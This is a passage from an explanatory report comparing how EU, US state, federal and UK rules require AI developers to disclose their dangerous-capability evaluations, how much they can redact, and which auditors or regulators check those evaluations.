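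Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst about what they couldn't see, as financial auditors sometimes do. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that only a legal mandate would change the balance of power. Publishing the original terms of access would also help, because readers could then see whether a company had narrowed them after a critical report.

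*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a writer involved with the campaign group ControlAI, makes the more basic objection that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from the companies. If outsiders have to demonstrate a danger before anybody acts, a weak or rushed test works in the developer's favour. This is a good argument against treating the absence of findings as permission to release a model. It is less persuasive against reviews like METR's or Barrett and colleagues', in which the developer has to argue that its model is safe and the reviewers challenge that argument.

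The shortage of reviewers is harder to fix quickly. NPR puts the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but such strict rules leave even fewer people available. The companies have also discussed stopping evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that applied to whole organisations, it would waste scarce expertise and prevent them from comparing companies.

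But people outside this small field can do much of the work. A virologist with no connection to AI can check an answer key, and Nguyen and Fithian used published data to find a flaw in METR's statistics. Developers could recruit many more such reviewers to check documents and transcripts, and save the few specialists in AI evaluation for work that requires running the model.

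## What do laws require to be disclosed, and to whom?

Most outside reviews of dangerous-capability evaluations so far have needed the developer's consent. Several governments now require developers to disclose something about their tests, but what they must disclose depends heavily on whether it goes to a regulator, an auditor or the public.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods and keep a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including the criteria, metrics and results. It must give this description on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but doesn't have to give it to the public.

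The details are in a Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Companies that don't sign the Code have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to sending the AI Office a report on each model. For every relevant evaluation, the report explains the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and how the scores compare with any human baseline. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the Office can ask for more.

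For the invented 400-question test, the AI Office would therefore get most of the ten items a reader needs to trust the 70%. But five samples are too few to check the answer key. If 15% of the key were wrong, there would still be a 44% chance that it was right on all five questions.

The company can't redact the AI Office's copy unless national-security law obliges it to. For the public, signatories publish only a summary, and only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results and safeguards, so it can omit the scoring and elicitation.

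The full report is due when the model goes on the market, but in some cases a company can send an interim version then and the rest up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore first read about a weak test after the release.

Signatories must also have independent external evaluators assess the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, they are exempt if the model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if they could not find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could apply fairly often because there are so few evaluators.

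The Code's examples of adequate access include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. These would satisfy much of AL3, the deepest level that Charnock and colleagues proposed, but the Code does not set them as a minimum. The evaluators' job is to test the model, not to judge the quality of the developer's own tests.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

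The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models that were on the market before the rules took effect (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

The Commission can now demand documents from a developer. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

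A Commission expert could use these powers to rerun a developer's test with better elicitation, and the developer could not simply refuse. But the Act requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets, so the public might never learn exactly what was wrong with the test.

### California and New York require public summaries

California's main disclosure law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53. Its fullest duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework describing how they set and assess danger thresholds. By the time they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

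SB 53 doesn't require a developer to describe its tasks, elicitation, scoring or comparison group. For the invented test, a developer could arguably comply by writing: "We tested whether the model could troubleshoot laboratory work. It scored 70%, above our threshold of 45%, so we added safeguards. An outside firm commented on our analysis." OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra contains far more detail. SB 53 probably makes more difference to companies that would otherwise publish nothing.

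Developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. No one outside the company is required to check either these or the public summaries.

The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, so a developer that honestly relied on a poor test might well avoid a penalty.

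New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act uses the same template as SB 53, but also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. That office might eventually ask for more detail about tests.

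An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. The New York State Senate's 2026 amendment, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the article containing that requirement and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53, which has no such requirement.

### California's rules for verifiers

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. Once designated, it must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methodologies, but it can redact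 trade secrets and dangerous details.

SB 813 is unusual because it requires evaluation methods to be disclosed to a public body, but these are the verifier's methods rather than the developer's, and no developer has to hire a verifier. A verifier's first yearly report is due at least 12 months after its designation, so if designations begin in 2028, no reports will be due before 2029.

The second law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors can conduct the audits the law covers. It sets rules for auditors' independence and conduct but no standard for what makes a good biology test.

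### What the Illinois audits will check

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The disclosure rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) are nearly the same as California's, but large developers must also hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with those rules. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the findings.

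The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer had to publish. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

Suppose the developer commits in its framework to run a laboratory troubleshooting test before every release, and to add extra safeguards if the score is above 45%. The auditor would have to check that the developer ran the test and added any safeguards the score called for. But if the framework doesn't require anyone to check the test's answer key, the auditor has no obvious duty to check it. The audit report has to describe the audit's own methodology, which could be excellent even if the troubleshooting test is useless.

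The audit covers the whole section of the act that contains the disclosure rules, including its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore examine whether a claim of low risk depends on a test that can't support it, although the good-faith exemption applies here too. The section allows only "necessary" redactions, so the auditor could also report any unjustified ones. METR did a similar check of Anthropic's redactions in 2025, but only because Anthropic agreed to it.

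Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets a redacted copy, and the developer can still redact the report if officials ask for access to it. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who has seen both the evidence and the complete report.

Lawmakers changed the bill partly to address concerns from Anthropic and others. According to Rewind 93.5, an Illinois radio station, the amendments clarified what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

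### The White House Accord and government testing

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive reports. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

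The auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or testing methodology. The auditor's reports go to the board, and the accord doesn't promise to publish them. It does say it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

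Illinois will accept compliance with a designated federal law or guidance document in place of its own rules, but only if that document requires equivalent independent audits. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't seem to qualify.

Government testing of unreleased models in the US and the UK also depends on the developer's agreement. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. A June 2026 presidential order set up a voluntary pre-release review of "covered frontier models", according to the trade publication PPC Land. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model.

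These agreements can give officials deeper access than a public summary would require, including access to the helpful-only models that the UK institute asks for. But they don't require developers to publish their methods, and the institutes decide how much to publish about their own methods.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What must be said about methods | Who receives it | Permitted redactions | Outside check |
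| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Evaluation strategies, criteria, metrics and results | AI Office, on request | No general right to redact; officials must protect trade secrets | If the Commission decides on one |
| EU Code (voluntary) | How the developer ran, scored and elicited each test, with samples | AI Office; the public may get a summary | AI Office's copy: only what national-security law requires. Public summary: sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | External evaluators test the model, with two exemptions |
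| California SB 53 | How thresholds work; summaries of assessments and results | Public; the state also gets confidential summaries on internal use | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | None |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Under SB 813, verifiers describe their own methodologies | State agency; the legislature gets yearly summaries | Much the same as SB 53, for the yearly reports | Voluntary for developers |
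| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Public and the state | Much the same as SB 53 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as SB 53, plus an audit report | Public and the state | Same as SB 53 | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Nothing specific | The company's board committee gets the auditor's reports | Not specified | An auditor or evaluator checks the controls |
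| US and UK institute agreements (voluntary) | Negotiated with each developer | The institute, which publishes selected results | Negotiated; the UK institute leaves out proprietary, sensitive and national-security information | The institute tests the model |

The state laws do the most to ensure that the public learns something about every new model they cover, but they mainly require companies to disclose results. The EU's Code produces much more information about methods, but nearly all of it is confidential. Confidential reports could still improve testing, because an official who reads every company's full report could spot gaps like those Reed and colleagues found in public reports and ask the weaker companies to match the better ones.

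None of these regimes requires an independent expert to decide, before release, whether a dangerous-capability evaluation measures the danger it is meant to measure. The Commission can examine that question but does not have to do so for each model. An Illinois auditor might consider it while looking for misleading statements. The other checks concern the model, the company's procedures or the people doing the checking.

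### How much should a developer be able to redact?

Developers have a reasonable case for some exemptions, since a full test report can contain hazardous details and valuable know-how, and documents held by a government can become public through a records request. The California Legislature said it kept internal risk assessments and incident reports confidential because disclosing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Companies may also write less down if they expect everything they send a government to become public.

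The main objection to broad exemptions is that they don't remove the developer's conflict of interest over redactions. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reads the Illinois act as giving developers discretion over redactions. California and Illinois require developers to describe what kind of material is missing and why, but only as far as the reason for secrecy permits. A developer could call an embarrassing weakness a trade secret and explain the redaction only vaguely. The attorney general could challenge the redaction in court as unnecessary, but would first need a reason to suspect it.

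Both states require developers to keep redacted information for five years. That could help investigators after a disaster, but it doesn't help a reader judge the test before release.

Protecting trade secrets is a much better reason to withhold information from competitors than from a regulator that must keep it confidential. The EU's Code makes this distinction, since the AI Office receives an almost unredacted report. In Illinois, the state's copy of the audit report can have the same redactions as the public's. This is hard to justify on commercial grounds because the act already exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests.

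The public wouldn't learn much more about methods if lawmakers only narrowed the exemptions. Under the American state laws, a developer needs a legal ground to redact a sentence about elicitation, but it can usually leave that sentence out of a summary without giving a reason. For example, SB 53 wouldn't clearly have required Anthropic to publish the maximum score that Ho and Berg looked for, so Anthropic would not have needed to redact it or explain its absence.
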